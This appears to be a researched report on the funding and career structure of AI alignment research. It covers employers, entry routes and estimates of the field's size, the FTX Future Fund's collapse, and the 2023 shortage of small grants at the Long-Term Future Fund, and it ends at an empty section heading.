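# Unstable funding, a growing number of alignment researchers, and what this does to research careers

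## Who pays for alignment research, and how people enter it

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes evaluation (tests of what a system can do and tends to do), security, and policy work on severe risks from AI. Around 2015 a few dozen people worked in this field. By 2025 more than a thousand did, paid by AI companies, universities, governments and a few philanthropic donors. The number of people has risen fairly steadily, but funding has come in surges and gaps, partly because so few donors fund work outside the companies. This mismatch affects whom organisations can hire and how long researchers can stay.

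### The four usual positions

Technical researchers mostly work at AI companies, universities or nonprofits, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. A smaller group works independently, living on personal grants or savings.

AI companies pay their safety researchers from revenue and investors' money, normally with no end date. The pay is high. 80,000 Hours puts the median for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area at $222,000 in 2020, and says leading AI companies often pay more. But the jobs are less secure than the contracts suggest. In May 2024 the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on preventing long-term disaster from advanced AI, left the company. The team then disbanded and OpenAI spread its work over other groups, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*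 (2024). One of the leaders, Jan Leike, complained that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, so safety researchers compete for a budget even inside a rich company. Around the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

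Nonprofits also pay salaries, but most depend on donations. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A grant to an organisation commonly covers one to three years, so an employee may have a permanent contract with an organisation whose existing funds will last eighteen months. This period, called the organisation's runway, matters more to the employee than the wording of the contract.

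Universities offer the longest commitments. Doctoral students usually have three to six years of support, from the university, a government research council or a philanthropic grant. Postdoctoral researchers get one to three years at a time. Tenured professors have permanent posts but still need new grants to pay students and buy computing time. 80,000 Hours guesses that academic safety posts pay less than those at companies and nonprofits.

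Independent researchers have funding for the shortest periods, since personal grants typically last from a few months to a year. Many of these grants have come from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which collects money from donors and makes small grants, often to individuals. Recipients have no manager, have to find an office, and must start applying for the next grant well before the current one runs out.

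Governments and venture-backed start-ups also employ a growing number of people, on much the same terms as other public bodies and young companies.

### From a first course to a salary

A typical entrant has a degree in computer science, mathematics or another quantitative subject and begins with an unpaid introductory course that takes some weeks of evenings. They then practise technical skills. The safety team at Google DeepMind once offered a rough test for engineers, repeated by 80,000 Hours, of whether they could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Someone without a job would have to live on savings for two months or more while doing this full-time. Some exceptionally able people move from other quantitative fields in less than a year, while others need several years.

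The entrant then applies to a mentored programme. MATS, one of the best known, pairs junior researchers with established ones for a project of about three months and pays them a stipend. ("Training programme" below covers both courses and mentored projects of this kind.) Places are scarce. Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, has said that juniors without a place apply for their own funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor will take them on. The hubs are mainly the Bay Area and London, where rents are high, so a gap of a few months between grants is expensive.

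At the end of the programme, the entrant has a piece of research and, more usefully, a mentor whose opinion employers trust. This may lead to a job. If it doesn't, a grant can pay for another six months on the same project, or the entrant can start a doctorate. The choice depends partly on the role the entrant wants. Research leads, who propose projects and manage teams, nearly always have a PhD. Contributors, who carry out the research, often don't need one, and many are software engineers.

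Almost every stage of this route depends on someone's decision to fund it. A donor supports the programme, a fund pays for the months after it, and a grant lets a nonprofit open a vacancy. The money often comes from the same donor each time, so a change of mind at one large foundation can affect an entrant two or three times within a year.

### What "talent-constrained" and "funding-constrained" mean

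People in the field have long argued about whether it lacks people or money. A field is talent-constrained when its funders have money left after paying for every project they judge good enough, and funding-constrained when they have to turn some of those projects down.

Suppose ten people apply to a funder. A grantmaker, who assesses applications and decides on or recommends grants, thinks six of the projects deserve money. If the funder can afford eight, it funds all six and has money left over, so another good researcher would get a grant at once but another donor would change nothing. If it can afford only four, it has to turn away two projects it wanted to fund. Another donor would then help immediately, while another researcher would mostly displace someone else.

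The funding bar is the lowest expected value at which a funder will still make a grant. When the budget in the example falls from eight grants to four, the bar rises from the sixth-best application to the fourth-best. The fifth-best application is then rejected, though it is no worse than before.

Grantmaking capacity, meaning how many grants or how much money the available grantmakers can assess in a year, also limits funding. If a grantmaker receives ten applications but has time to assess only five, good projects can go unfunded even though money is available. Applicants who hear nothing will assume that funds are short, while the donor may see the unspent money and assume that there are too few good applicants.

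Both labels are too coarse for most practical decisions, because "talent" covers people who cannot replace one another. 80,000 Hours says jobs in technical safety are hard to get because there are too few managers. A nonprofit can have plenty of applicants and enough money to pay them, and still hire nobody because no senior person has time to supervise them. It is short of talent, but the people it lacks are senior, so a beginner who quits a job after hearing about the shortage will not fill it.

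### How many people work in the field

No register of AI safety researchers exists, and the large AI companies do not publish the size of their safety staff. Stephen McAleese has made the most detailed public estimates, which count full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one. For 2022 he estimated 400 FTEs, of which 300 were technical and 100 were non-technical (policy, governance and advocacy). His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates 1,100 FTEs, of which 600 are technical and 500 non-technical. 80,000 Hours also estimated about 300 technical workers for 2022, but it averaged three estimates, including McAleese's, so its figure adds little independent support.

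He lists every organisation he can find and the year it was founded, and guesses how many staff each one has from its team page, LinkedIn and publications. He then adds up the active organisations for each year since 2010 and fits a curve to the totals. The technical list for 2025 has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is the largest, with 50 FTEs, and several organisations consist of one person.

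The count for the whole field rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years, which is compound growth of 40% a year (the cube root of 2.75 is 1.40). The same calculation gives 26% for technical work and 71% for non-technical work. However, McAleese's fitted curves rise by only 21% a year for technical FTEs and 24% for technical organisations.

Part of the gap arises because McAleese's curves start in 2010 and include a decade of slow growth, whereas the two totals cover only the faster years after 2022. A larger part probably comes from a change in how he estimated past staff numbers. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation began small and grew evenly to its present size, and his curve for researchers rose by 28% a year. In 2025 he assumed that each organisation had its present staff from the day it opened, which inflates the early numbers and makes later growth look slower. Google DeepMind, for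 example, enters the data with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company began. A reader who had been around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people worldwide did such work then, against about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high.

The list has also grown. It held about 20 technical organisations in 2022, but the 2025 list has 39 entries for organisations that already existed then. So some of the apparent growth comes from McAleese finding people who were already there. One can estimate the size of this effect by adding up the staff in his 2025 tables as he does, but counting only the organisations that existed in 2022.

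| | The two published totals, 2022 to 2025 | Growth a year | The 2025 list carried back to 2022 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 to 600 | 26% | 386 to 604 | 16% |
| Non-technical | 100 to 500 | 71% | 294 to 489 | 18% |
| Total | 400 to 1,100 | 40% | 680 to 1,093 | 17% |

The right-hand figures are too low because they count staff hired later as already employed in 2022. The left-hand figures are too high because the 2022 list was incomplete. The field certainly grew, with growth in organisations of this kind most likely between 17% and 40% a year.

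The 71% figure is the least reliable. Several large entries on the non-technical list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, existed well before 2022 and work on many questions besides severe risks. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which McAleese counts at 25 FTEs, told him that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. McAleese gives a growth rate of about 30% a year for non-technical work, but he takes it from a straight line, which has no constant percentage growth rate. The number of researchers using the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. This is better evidence of a real surge, though some will have adopted a newly popular label for work they were already doing.

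Other people hardly appear in the count. McAleese looks for organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, and 80,000 Hours notes that much relevant academic research carries no such label. The count can be too low even for labelled groups: a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10. Independent researchers are now almost absent. The 2022 estimate included about 80 people in a line for independents, academics outside the listed groups and participants in training programmes, but the 2025 table has no such line. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher. McAleese replied that his new staffing assumption explained part of those rises. The count also includes some people it shouldn't, because the technical list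 covers the staff of MATS and of Constellation, a research centre, many of whom support researchers rather than do research. On balance, 1,100 is probably too low for AI safety. A count of alignment researchers alone would be smaller, and nobody seems to have made one.

The largest unknown is how many people work on safety at the companies. McAleese counts 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, 85 in all, but says this could be an underestimate. There seems to be no 2026 count of the whole field, but there is one for the companies. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search public profiles and websites for safety staff at those three companies and xAI. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, her article in Mint, reports that the firm found 373 people among more than 11,000 employees,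 including 119 at Anthropic. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included security work, the protection of users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and people who report software bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none would supply its own. Replacing McAleese's 85 with the 373 would raise his technical total by almost half, although many of the added people would fall outside what he set out to count.

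## Plentiful funding and the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, 2015 to 2022

In 2015 the few donors interested in AI safety had more money than good projects to spend it on. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy added $1 million, which it estimated the remaining high-quality proposals needed. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) mentions other funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones. Two research institutes, at Oxford and Cambridge, had raised large academic grants but looked as if they might not fill all their posts.

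80,000 Hours was writing for members of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of AI safety's early donors and organisations came from it. The movement's most distinctive career advice was "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. 80,000 Hours now wanted fewer people to do that and more to do the research themselves.

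80,000 Hours expected the imbalance between funding and researchers to grow. Open Philanthropy was giving away tens of millions of dollars a year across all its causes, seemed to be planning for hundreds of millions within a couple of years, and might eventually give $8 billion. To spend this over 40 years while earning 5% on the remainder, it would have to give away about $470 million a year. Nothing was increasing the number of researchers at a comparable rate. The skills took years to learn and few people were interested, so 80,000 Hours doubted that higher salaries would help much. It also said that some money went unspent because some funders doubted the research could make progress at all and were waiting for somebody to show that it could.

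80,000 Hours called a cause talent-constrained when one more paid worker with a particular skill would achieve much more than a donation equal to that worker's salary. This definition covers only workers who already have a job and leaves out how hard the job is to get, an omission that caused a good deal of trouble later.

### What organisations would give up to keep a recent hire

80,000 Hours tried to measure the shortage by asking organisations how much their staff were worth to them in donations. Its *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017) drew only 12 answers, with a median of $307,000 for the last person hired. Its *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) gives the results of two larger surveys, of 38 people in August 2017 and 37 in June 2018, mostly at a leaders' meeting in Oakland, California. In these surveys,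 80,000 Hours mainly asked leaders how much money they would need today to make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years, if that person could not work for anyone else during that time. Leaders also rated, from 0 to 4, how much talent and funding limited their organisations.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $0.5 million to $19 million | $0.38 million to $20 million |
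| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1.0 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |
| Held back by talent, average | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Held back by funding, average | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The respondents came from effective altruism organisations of all kinds, including animal and global health charities, so most of these figures are not specific to AI safety. The exception is from 2018, when 18 people said how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an early alignment nonprofit). The median answer was $2.5 million.

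These numbers are very uncertain. Between 23 and 27 people answered each question about recent hires, many of them after a couple of minutes' thought, and in 2018 the answers for a senior hire differed about fiftyfold between the 10th and the 90th percentile. Another question from the first survey is probably more informative. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) reports that leaders estimated they would do 48% more good with twice as large a pool of applicants, and 36% more with twice the funding. Leaders again valued people above money, but by a much smaller margin than $1 million per employee suggests.

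One reason for the high prices is that extra donations were worth little to the people answering. If an organisation can raise whatever it needs, another $1 million will sit in the bank, and its leader loses little by offering to give it up. This raises the price put on an employee even if the employee is no more useful to the organisation. Four of the 37 respondents in 2018 worked at Open Philanthropy, which had little need for donations.

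The question also concerned people whom the organisation had already found, trained and come to trust. A leader who loses such a person has to find and train a replacement, who may be worse. Job-seekers needed to know the value of the next hire, which is lower than that of the last one for this reason. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much*, a later look at the same figures, advises readers not to rely on them when choosing a career.

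### A year of applications without an offer

In 2019 a member of the movement, writing under a pseudonym, posted *After one year of applying for EA jobs* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The post lists 20 applications in twelve months, none of which led to an offer. The author withdrew from three, and the other 17 were unsuccessful, including one where the employer decided to hire nobody and one where the employer never replied. The author had a strong academic record, having ranked 16th among about 6,000 medical students in Germany and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying.

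The applications took seven or eight weeks of full-time work, mostly on test tasks, or about twice that including time spent finding vacancies and looking into visas. The longest single application took 50 hours, and employers paid for the applicant's time in only four of the 20 cases. The author had understood from the movement that it badly needed people, but concluded after the rejections that it needed other people.

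Few of the 20 jobs had much to do with AI, so the account is mainly evidence about a related job market that shared many of the same funders. One reader who replied to it had looked for work closer to AI safety. In 2018 this person studied machine learning for 175 hours and applied for a fellowship at OpenAI, which rejected them more than six months later. They also flew from Germany to San Francisco to ask for advice and learn about jobs, a trip that cost between 10% and 50% of their readily available savings. They eventually got a fixed-term place on a research programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the same programme that had rejected the original poster after those 50 hours of work.

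Seventeen failed applications may not mean that the candidate was weak. 80,000 Hours put the usual chance of success at under 10% per application, sometimes well under. Someone with a 5% chance each time would have about a 42% chance of failing 17 times in a row, and someone with a 10% chance each time would have about a 17% chance. These figures treat the applications as independent, which is generous, since employers look for similar things. There were also few vacancies. 80,000 Hours counted about 20 organisations with some 20 to 40 openings a year between them. At around the same time, a survey of the movement's members found 607 people who had not yet worked at such an organisation but had applied to one or planned to work at one.

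### How a field can lack people and still turn them away

80,000 Hours had already offered an explanation in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018). Most of the organisations had fewer than 30 staff and too few managers to supervise newcomers, and a team that grows too fast becomes hard to coordinate. Each organisation could therefore take only a few new people a year, so it badly wanted the best person for each place but rejected all the other applicants, however many were good.

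80,000 Hours illustrates this with invented numbers, in which supervising one employee takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time a year. Candidate A would produce work worth $150,000, B $110,000 and C $100,000. After the cost of supervision, A adds $50,000, B $10,000 and C nothing. The organisation would pay a good deal to keep A but has no reason to hire C, even though C's work is worth two-thirds as much as A's. A donor's offer to pay C's salary wouldn't change this, because the organisation is short of management time.

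A reader of the same post thought that organisations would still hire nearly everyone who could lead a research group or run an office without much help, because they may reduce a manager's workload. But even a manager who did nothing but train junior staff could not train dozens at once. Another reader suggested that the organisations were really short of "capacity to deploy additional talent".

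This seems right to me as a description of the junior jobs, but there was a real shortage of certain skills too.

80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* names several kinds of people in short supply, among them machine learning researchers who could define new lines of safety work and people who could run a nonprofit of up to 50 staff. Posts for them stay open because very few applicants have the skills. Large funders had entered the field from 2014 onwards, and demand for these people rose faster than anyone could train them. For other posts, the shortage was already easing. Some that would have been hard to fill two years earlier now drew so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell which were best.

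Open Philanthropy was rich but still grew slowly. According to Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*, hiring research analysts was one of its top priorities for 2018, and it hired five people from that year's recruiting round. It often needed an in-person trial of about two months to tell who suited the job.

*The career and the community* (2019) calls the slogan "talent-constrained" very misleading and says it led talented people, especially recent graduates, to look for jobs they could not get and then to lose faith in the movement. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours put a notice at the top of its old articles on the subject, warning that they could mislead anyone who had not read its clarifications. It now preferred to name the particular skills a field lacked.

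### The FTX Future Fund

Three years later, a new donor made money look more plentiful than ever. Sam Bankman-Fried had founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and its philanthropic arm launched the Future Fund in February 2022. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) promised at least $100 million that year, and in principle up to $1 billion, for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The safe development of AI was one of the fund's main interests, and it was especially keen on projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

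The fund's staff chose some grants themselves, and anyone could apply through an open call that lasted three weeks. The fund also gave budgets to "regrantors", part-time grantmakers who could recommend grants to people they knew or had found. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* describes a first group of 21, most with budgets between $250,000 and a few million dollars. By April there were more than 100 regrantors, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for the experiment.

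By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The fund's own breakdown follows (the amounts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

| Route | Grants | Amount | Grants for AI | Amount for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
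| Total | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

AI received about 15% of the Future Fund's money but 29% of its grants. The average AI grant was about $260,000, compared with $600,000 for other grants. Four in five AI grants came through regrantors. Some of the $34 million that the fund gave to the effective altruism movement may also have helped people into AI safety.

The fund was selective in its open call, but its regrantors could be far more generous. The open call drew more than 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 69, about 4%. The fund checked regrantors' recommendations mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with its charitable status, usually within 72 hours, and largely left them to judge whether a project was worth the money. It paid regrantors according to both the quality and the volume of their grants, and any budget they had not used after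 six months lapsed, so a regrantor with a large unspent budget had good reason to approve a doubtful project.

The fund also steered regrantors away from organisations that other effective altruist donors already supported, because it wanted new projects and new people. It favoured regrantors who did not already have easy access to money. This brought in people whom the usual funders would have missed, but left many recipients with no second funder to fall back on. The fund kept its list of regrantors private, which protected them from a flood of requests but left newcomers who did not know any regrantors with no way to approach one.

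Nobody seems to have counted how many people changed their plans because of the new money, but signs of a rush are easy to find. The 1,700 applications were more than four times McAleese's estimate of the number of people working full-time on AI safety that year, although the call covered many other subjects. The LTFF invited applications from people who wanted time to learn the skills for technical safety research. On the EA Forum, which had been full of advice on coping with rejection three years earlier, a post in March 2022 told readers to get their CVs ready for a big hiring round, and one in April urged people in mid-career to "strongly consider switching".

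### Bankruptcy, unpaid grants and clawbacks

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team announced the same day that they had resigned and that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars of customers' money to cover losses at his hedge fund. He denied it, but a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

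Some grantees had been promised grants that would now never arrive, and they might already have left a job, hired an assistant or signed a lease because of them. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a 2023 Reuters report, some researchers at leading universities lost funds they had been counting on. At least 20 had received grants of more than $100,000 each, and university projects had received over $13 million in all, a total that covers every subject the fund supported.

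Other grantees had received their money but were afraid to spend it, because they might face a clawback, a legal demand to return it. A bankrupt company's administrators collect what they can for the people it owes. They can sometimes recover gifts from the years just before the collapse, since the company got nothing of value in return. The Future Fund had made all its grants within the previous nine months. Grantees who stopped spending had nothing to live on, but those who carried on risked owing a year's income they had already spent. Reuters found researchers who were trying to return their grants before anyone ordered them to. Some grantees also felt they ought to return the money whatever the law required, because it might have belonged to FTX's customers.

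Little help was available in the first weeks. Nonlinear, a nonprofit, offered emergency grants to Future Fund grantees who could get by with less than $10,000. Another scheme had $6,000 in total to give. The Future of Life Institute had a generous fellowship for doctoral students, but its deadline was four days after the bankruptcy. The US National Science Foundation had announced $20 million for AI safety research, but the first deadline was in May 2023, too late for anyone who needed money for rent in December.

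### Open Philanthropy's rescue

Open Philanthropy ran the largest rescue effort, inviting affected grantees to apply if they worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community around these causes. It accepted applications from people whose grants had never arrived, and from people who had received money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. To save time, it asked applicants to send the proposals they had already written for the Future Fund. It aimed to answer urgent applications by the applicant's deadline, and non-urgent ones it was unsure of within about six weeks.

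Open Philanthropy judged the applications by the same standard as its other grants for long-term causes, though it gave some weight to stability after such a sudden shock. It did not promise to replace what FTX had offered, and it said that it expected its funding bar to rise and might have to turn down a sizeable share of the applicants. A project that a regrantor had approved in three days in the spring now had to meet Open Philanthropy's standard, which was higher and still rising.

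Some grantees asked whether Open Philanthropy would guarantee them against clawbacks. A guarantee might have cost little, since the administrators might never pursue small grants, and it would have let grantees get on with their work. Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer one. One reader of its announcement pointed out that a rich guarantor would give lawyers a reason to sue graduate students who otherwise had too little money to be worth suing.

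Open Philanthropy recommended a total of $753,162 in career transition grants for individuals who needed to find something else to do. At $25,000 each, this would cover about 30 people for a few months. Many of the recipients had entered the field only that year. The total excludes rescue grants to organisations and some other recipients, which Open Philanthropy lists separately.

The higher bar also affected researchers who had never received FTX funding. Applicants who would have gone to the Future Fund now competed with them for Open Philanthropy's money. Individuals could still apply to the LTFF, but it also ran short of money in 2023.

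## The shortage of small grants in 2023

For several years grantmakers had told the alignment researcher John Wentworth that they could pay for every project they found promising and still have money left. In the summer of 2023 they began telling him the opposite. That July, in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023), he reported that Lightspeed Grants, a new fund backed mainly by the wealthy donor Jaan Tallinn, had received far more promising applications than it could pay for. He also wrote that the LTFF, which had funded his own work, could no longer afford all the grants it wanted to make.

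Wentworth warned that he was not a grantmaker, was mostly passing on what he had heard in conversation, and did not know whether the shortage would last. He wrote that donors who had held back because the field seemed rich should give now. Earning to give might also make sense again, though anyone who committed to it would be betting on a long shortage. He suggested that applicants might do better by asking for less, whereas grantmakers had usually told people to ask for more. He also thought that grants for training beginners and recruiting newcomers now made much less sense to funders, who had used them to turn spare money into good applicants and no longer had money to spare.

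Lightspeed's own figures support him, but less strongly than the number of applications suggests. About 600 applicants asked for about $150 million, and the fund had planned to give away $5 million. But most of the applicants would not have received money in a good year either. One of Lightspeed's evaluators gave a better measure in August, in a comment on *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* (2023). The evaluator had found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard of earlier years, thought more time would have turned up another $5 million to $10 million, and expected the fund to give away $5 million to $10 million. On these estimates, Lightspeed could pay for between a sixth and two-thirds of the grants it considered good enough.

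Several readers of Wentworth's post thought the shortage had begun earlier than he believed. One dated it to the collapse of FTX, after which the people and projects that the Future Fund had attracted applied to the remaining funders. Nonlinear's first funding round received about 500 applications. The LTFF had raised its bar for funding at the end of 2022, so the shortage probably began before the summer of 2023 and only became widely known then.

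A reader from FAR AI, an alignment research nonprofit, would still rather hire someone who met its standard than have that person earn money and donate it. But the reader thought the two options had become much closer in value, and that a good earner with little talent for safety research might do more by donating.

### The Long-Term Future Fund runs short

The report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) grants from January 2022 to April 2023. In those sixteen months, the LTFF paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million. It accepted 50.0% of the applications it fully assessed, or 37.4% when counting desk rejections, the applications that managers turned down without a full assessment.

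Applications to the fund had risen from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. By the spring it was spending about $1 million a month, and on 3 July it had $992,870 in reserve, enough for one more month. The managers put on hold roughly the lowest-ranked 40% of the grants that met their bar for funding. They had already raised that bar, and under the new standard they would have refused 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022.

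In 2023, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the LTFF with a temporary matching offer. It would add $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. Both sides wanted the LTFF to be more independent, and Open Philanthropy also wanted to protect its reputation by loosening its ties. The maximum match was more than Open Philanthropy had given in all of 2022, when it supplied about 45% of the $7.4 million donated to the LTFF, or a little over $3 million. But the LTFF would get the full match only if other donors gave $1.75 million, and they had recently been giving about $100,000 a month. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies had done badly, and other organisations that had lost FTX funding were asking the same donors for help.

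Around the end of August the LTFF appealed for $2.7 million from individuals over six months. Linch Zhang (2023), a fund manager, wrote the appeal with Caleb Parikh, who ran the LTFF's parent organisation, EA Funds. They put the fund's ideal budget for the period at $6.2 million, which was $1 million a month plus $200,000 for running costs. On past trends individuals would give about $700,000, which Open Philanthropy's match would raise to $2.1 million, leaving a gap of $4.1 million. A further $2 million from individuals would close the gap, because Open Philanthropy would add $2.1 million to the first $1.05 million before its match reached the limit.

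Some of the best applications on hold came from people who had just finished MATS and wanted to continue their projects. Parikh guessed that $100 now was as useful to the fund as $140 three months later, when the usual December donations would arrive. A reader asked why, in that case, the LTFF did not pay each researcher for three months and make up the rest in December. Zhang replied that even a twelve-month grant was hard to live with. With three-month grants, Zhang said, many people would spend much of the time looking for jobs, project leads would struggle to hire, and some researchers would leave for companies or universities. The reader still preferred fourteen researchers on short grants to ten on full ones. Zhang also pointed out that the fund could not plan around money that a donor was only thinking of giving.

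By 13 September donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, worth $3.3 million after matching. The fund could then spend about $550,000 a month, $450,000 less than it wanted. Donors had used up the whole match by late December. The fund's bar for grants peaked around September and had fallen back to about its early 2023 level by spring 2024, according to the report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

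| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Amount paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Amount per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Acceptance rate without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Acceptance rate with desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The LTFF made fewer grants, but their average size stayed the same, so the shortage fell on the applicants it refused. An applicant's chance of success halved. Weaker applications may explain part of the drop, but the fund does not publish a measure of their quality. The figures also include other cause areas, such as biosecurity, and the eleven-month average does not show how bad the worst weeks were, around September.

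### Why individuals were hit harder than organisations

Stephen McAleese compared the two funders in a comment on Wentworth's post. In 2022, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants with a median of $239,000, spending over $70 million in total. The LTFF made 135 with a median of $19,000, spending about $5 million. It made most of the small grants but accounted for about 7% of the two funders' combined spending, and by July 2023 it had a month's reserves.

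McAleese thought that the work of assessing applications also favoured organisations. Suppose a grantmaker has 500 hours a year for assessments and spends 10 hours on each grant, whatever its size (both numbers are invented). It can make 50 grants a year, which would total almost $12 million at Open Philanthropy's median size but only $950,000 at the LTFF's. A funder with plenty of money and little time will therefore tend to make large grants, even if it thinks a dollar does as much good in a small one.

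A shortage of money also makes grantmakers' time scarcer, because rejected applications take time to assess. When the LTFF accepted half of the applications it assessed, it assessed two for every one it funded. At an acceptance rate of 23.7%, it assessed more than four. If each assessment takes 10 hours, the time spent per grant rises from 20 hours to 42.

The LTFF's managers had far less time for each application than the 10 hours in the example. Asya Bergal, who was preparing to step down as chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week alongside their main jobs. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, which left about five managers with roughly one to three hours for each. The median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days, but some applicants waited much longer.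 Bergal had tried to recruit more managers, but good researchers usually wanted to concentrate on their research, and less able recruits added to her workload because she had to check their work.

The example's weak point is its assumption that all grants take equally long to assess. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the fund, replied to Bergal that new organisations with large budgets had been particularly slow to assess, which made the LTFF more likely to fund individuals. In the example, a large grant would lose its advantage only if it took about 126 hours. Renewing a grant to a nonprofit the funder knows well should take much less time than that, but assessing an unfamiliar organisation with a new plan might take that long. Kagan also said that managers with little time relied on their personal networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money.

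McAleese had suggested that Redwood Research, an established alignment nonprofit, might find it easier to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than an individual would to get $10,000 from the LTFF. Another reader thought the division was instead between applicants grantmakers knew and those they did not. Kagan's account supports this. Individuals still suffered more on average, because fewer of them had a record that a funder could check quickly. Individual applicants can also multiply faster than organisations, which take time to set up, so a sudden rise in interest reaches the small funds first.

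### Whether Open Philanthropy lacked money or grantmakers

Open Philanthropy could easily have closed the LTFF's gap of $450,000 a month. That was $5.4 million a year, less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety in 2022. McAleese suggested that the LTFF simply ask for more. Readers disagreed about why Open Philanthropy was not already spending more.

One reader of the LTFF's appeal had asked Open Philanthropy's staff about this at a conference, and they answered that they had too few qualified people to assess AI safety grants. Another reader objected that Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its bar for grants after the FTX collapse because less money was available in total, as a funder does when money is short. According to a reader, about half of Open Philanthropy's past grants for long-term causes would not have met the new bar.

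Skoglund and Jona (2023), in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, concluded that Open Philanthropy's AI teams were short of staff rather than money, citing Ajeya Cotra, the only grantmaker there who worked mainly on technical safety. Cotra advertised for colleagues that October in *New roles on my team* (Cotra, 2023). When readers asked why she had not done so sooner, she replied that she had begun making grants only in the autumn of 2022, had almost immediately had to work full-time on rescue grants for people who had lost FTX money, and had started hiring once those were done in January. FTX's collapse had therefore taken up staff time at Open Philanthropy as well as reducing the field's funding.

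Peter Favaloro, who later built up a second technical team at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of grantmaking capacity had limited its technical grants too much. The team's later growth fits this account. Open Philanthropy (2025) reported $40 million in technical safety grants in 2024 and expected more than $130 million in 2025. Its donors may also have become willing to spend faster, so the growth is not proof. But Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes the same obstacle even with tens of billions of dollars expected.

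Both explanations can be true, because a funder with too few grantmakers may also raise its bar to save money for later years. Another $1 million given to Open Philanthropy's technical programme in mid-2023 would probably have gone unspent until Cotra had time to allocate it, whereas the LTFF would have spent it on projects already on hold. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager at the LTFF, wanted to fund between a third and a half of one batch of AI safety applications, but the LTFF was on course to fund a much smaller share.

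Total funding for AI safety may not have fallen much. McAleese projected that the main funders connected with effective altruism would spend about 30% less on it in 2023 than in 2022. Skoglund and Jona expected some decline but doubted that figure, because it seemed to leave out part of Open Philanthropy's spending. They also reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder backed mainly by Tallinn, expected to give $30 million to $42 million across all its causes, up from about $18 million in 2022. Five new grantmaking bodies had started that year. Four of them had promised a total of $8.5 million to $9.7 million, though donors might have given some of this money anyway.

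### AI Safety Camp

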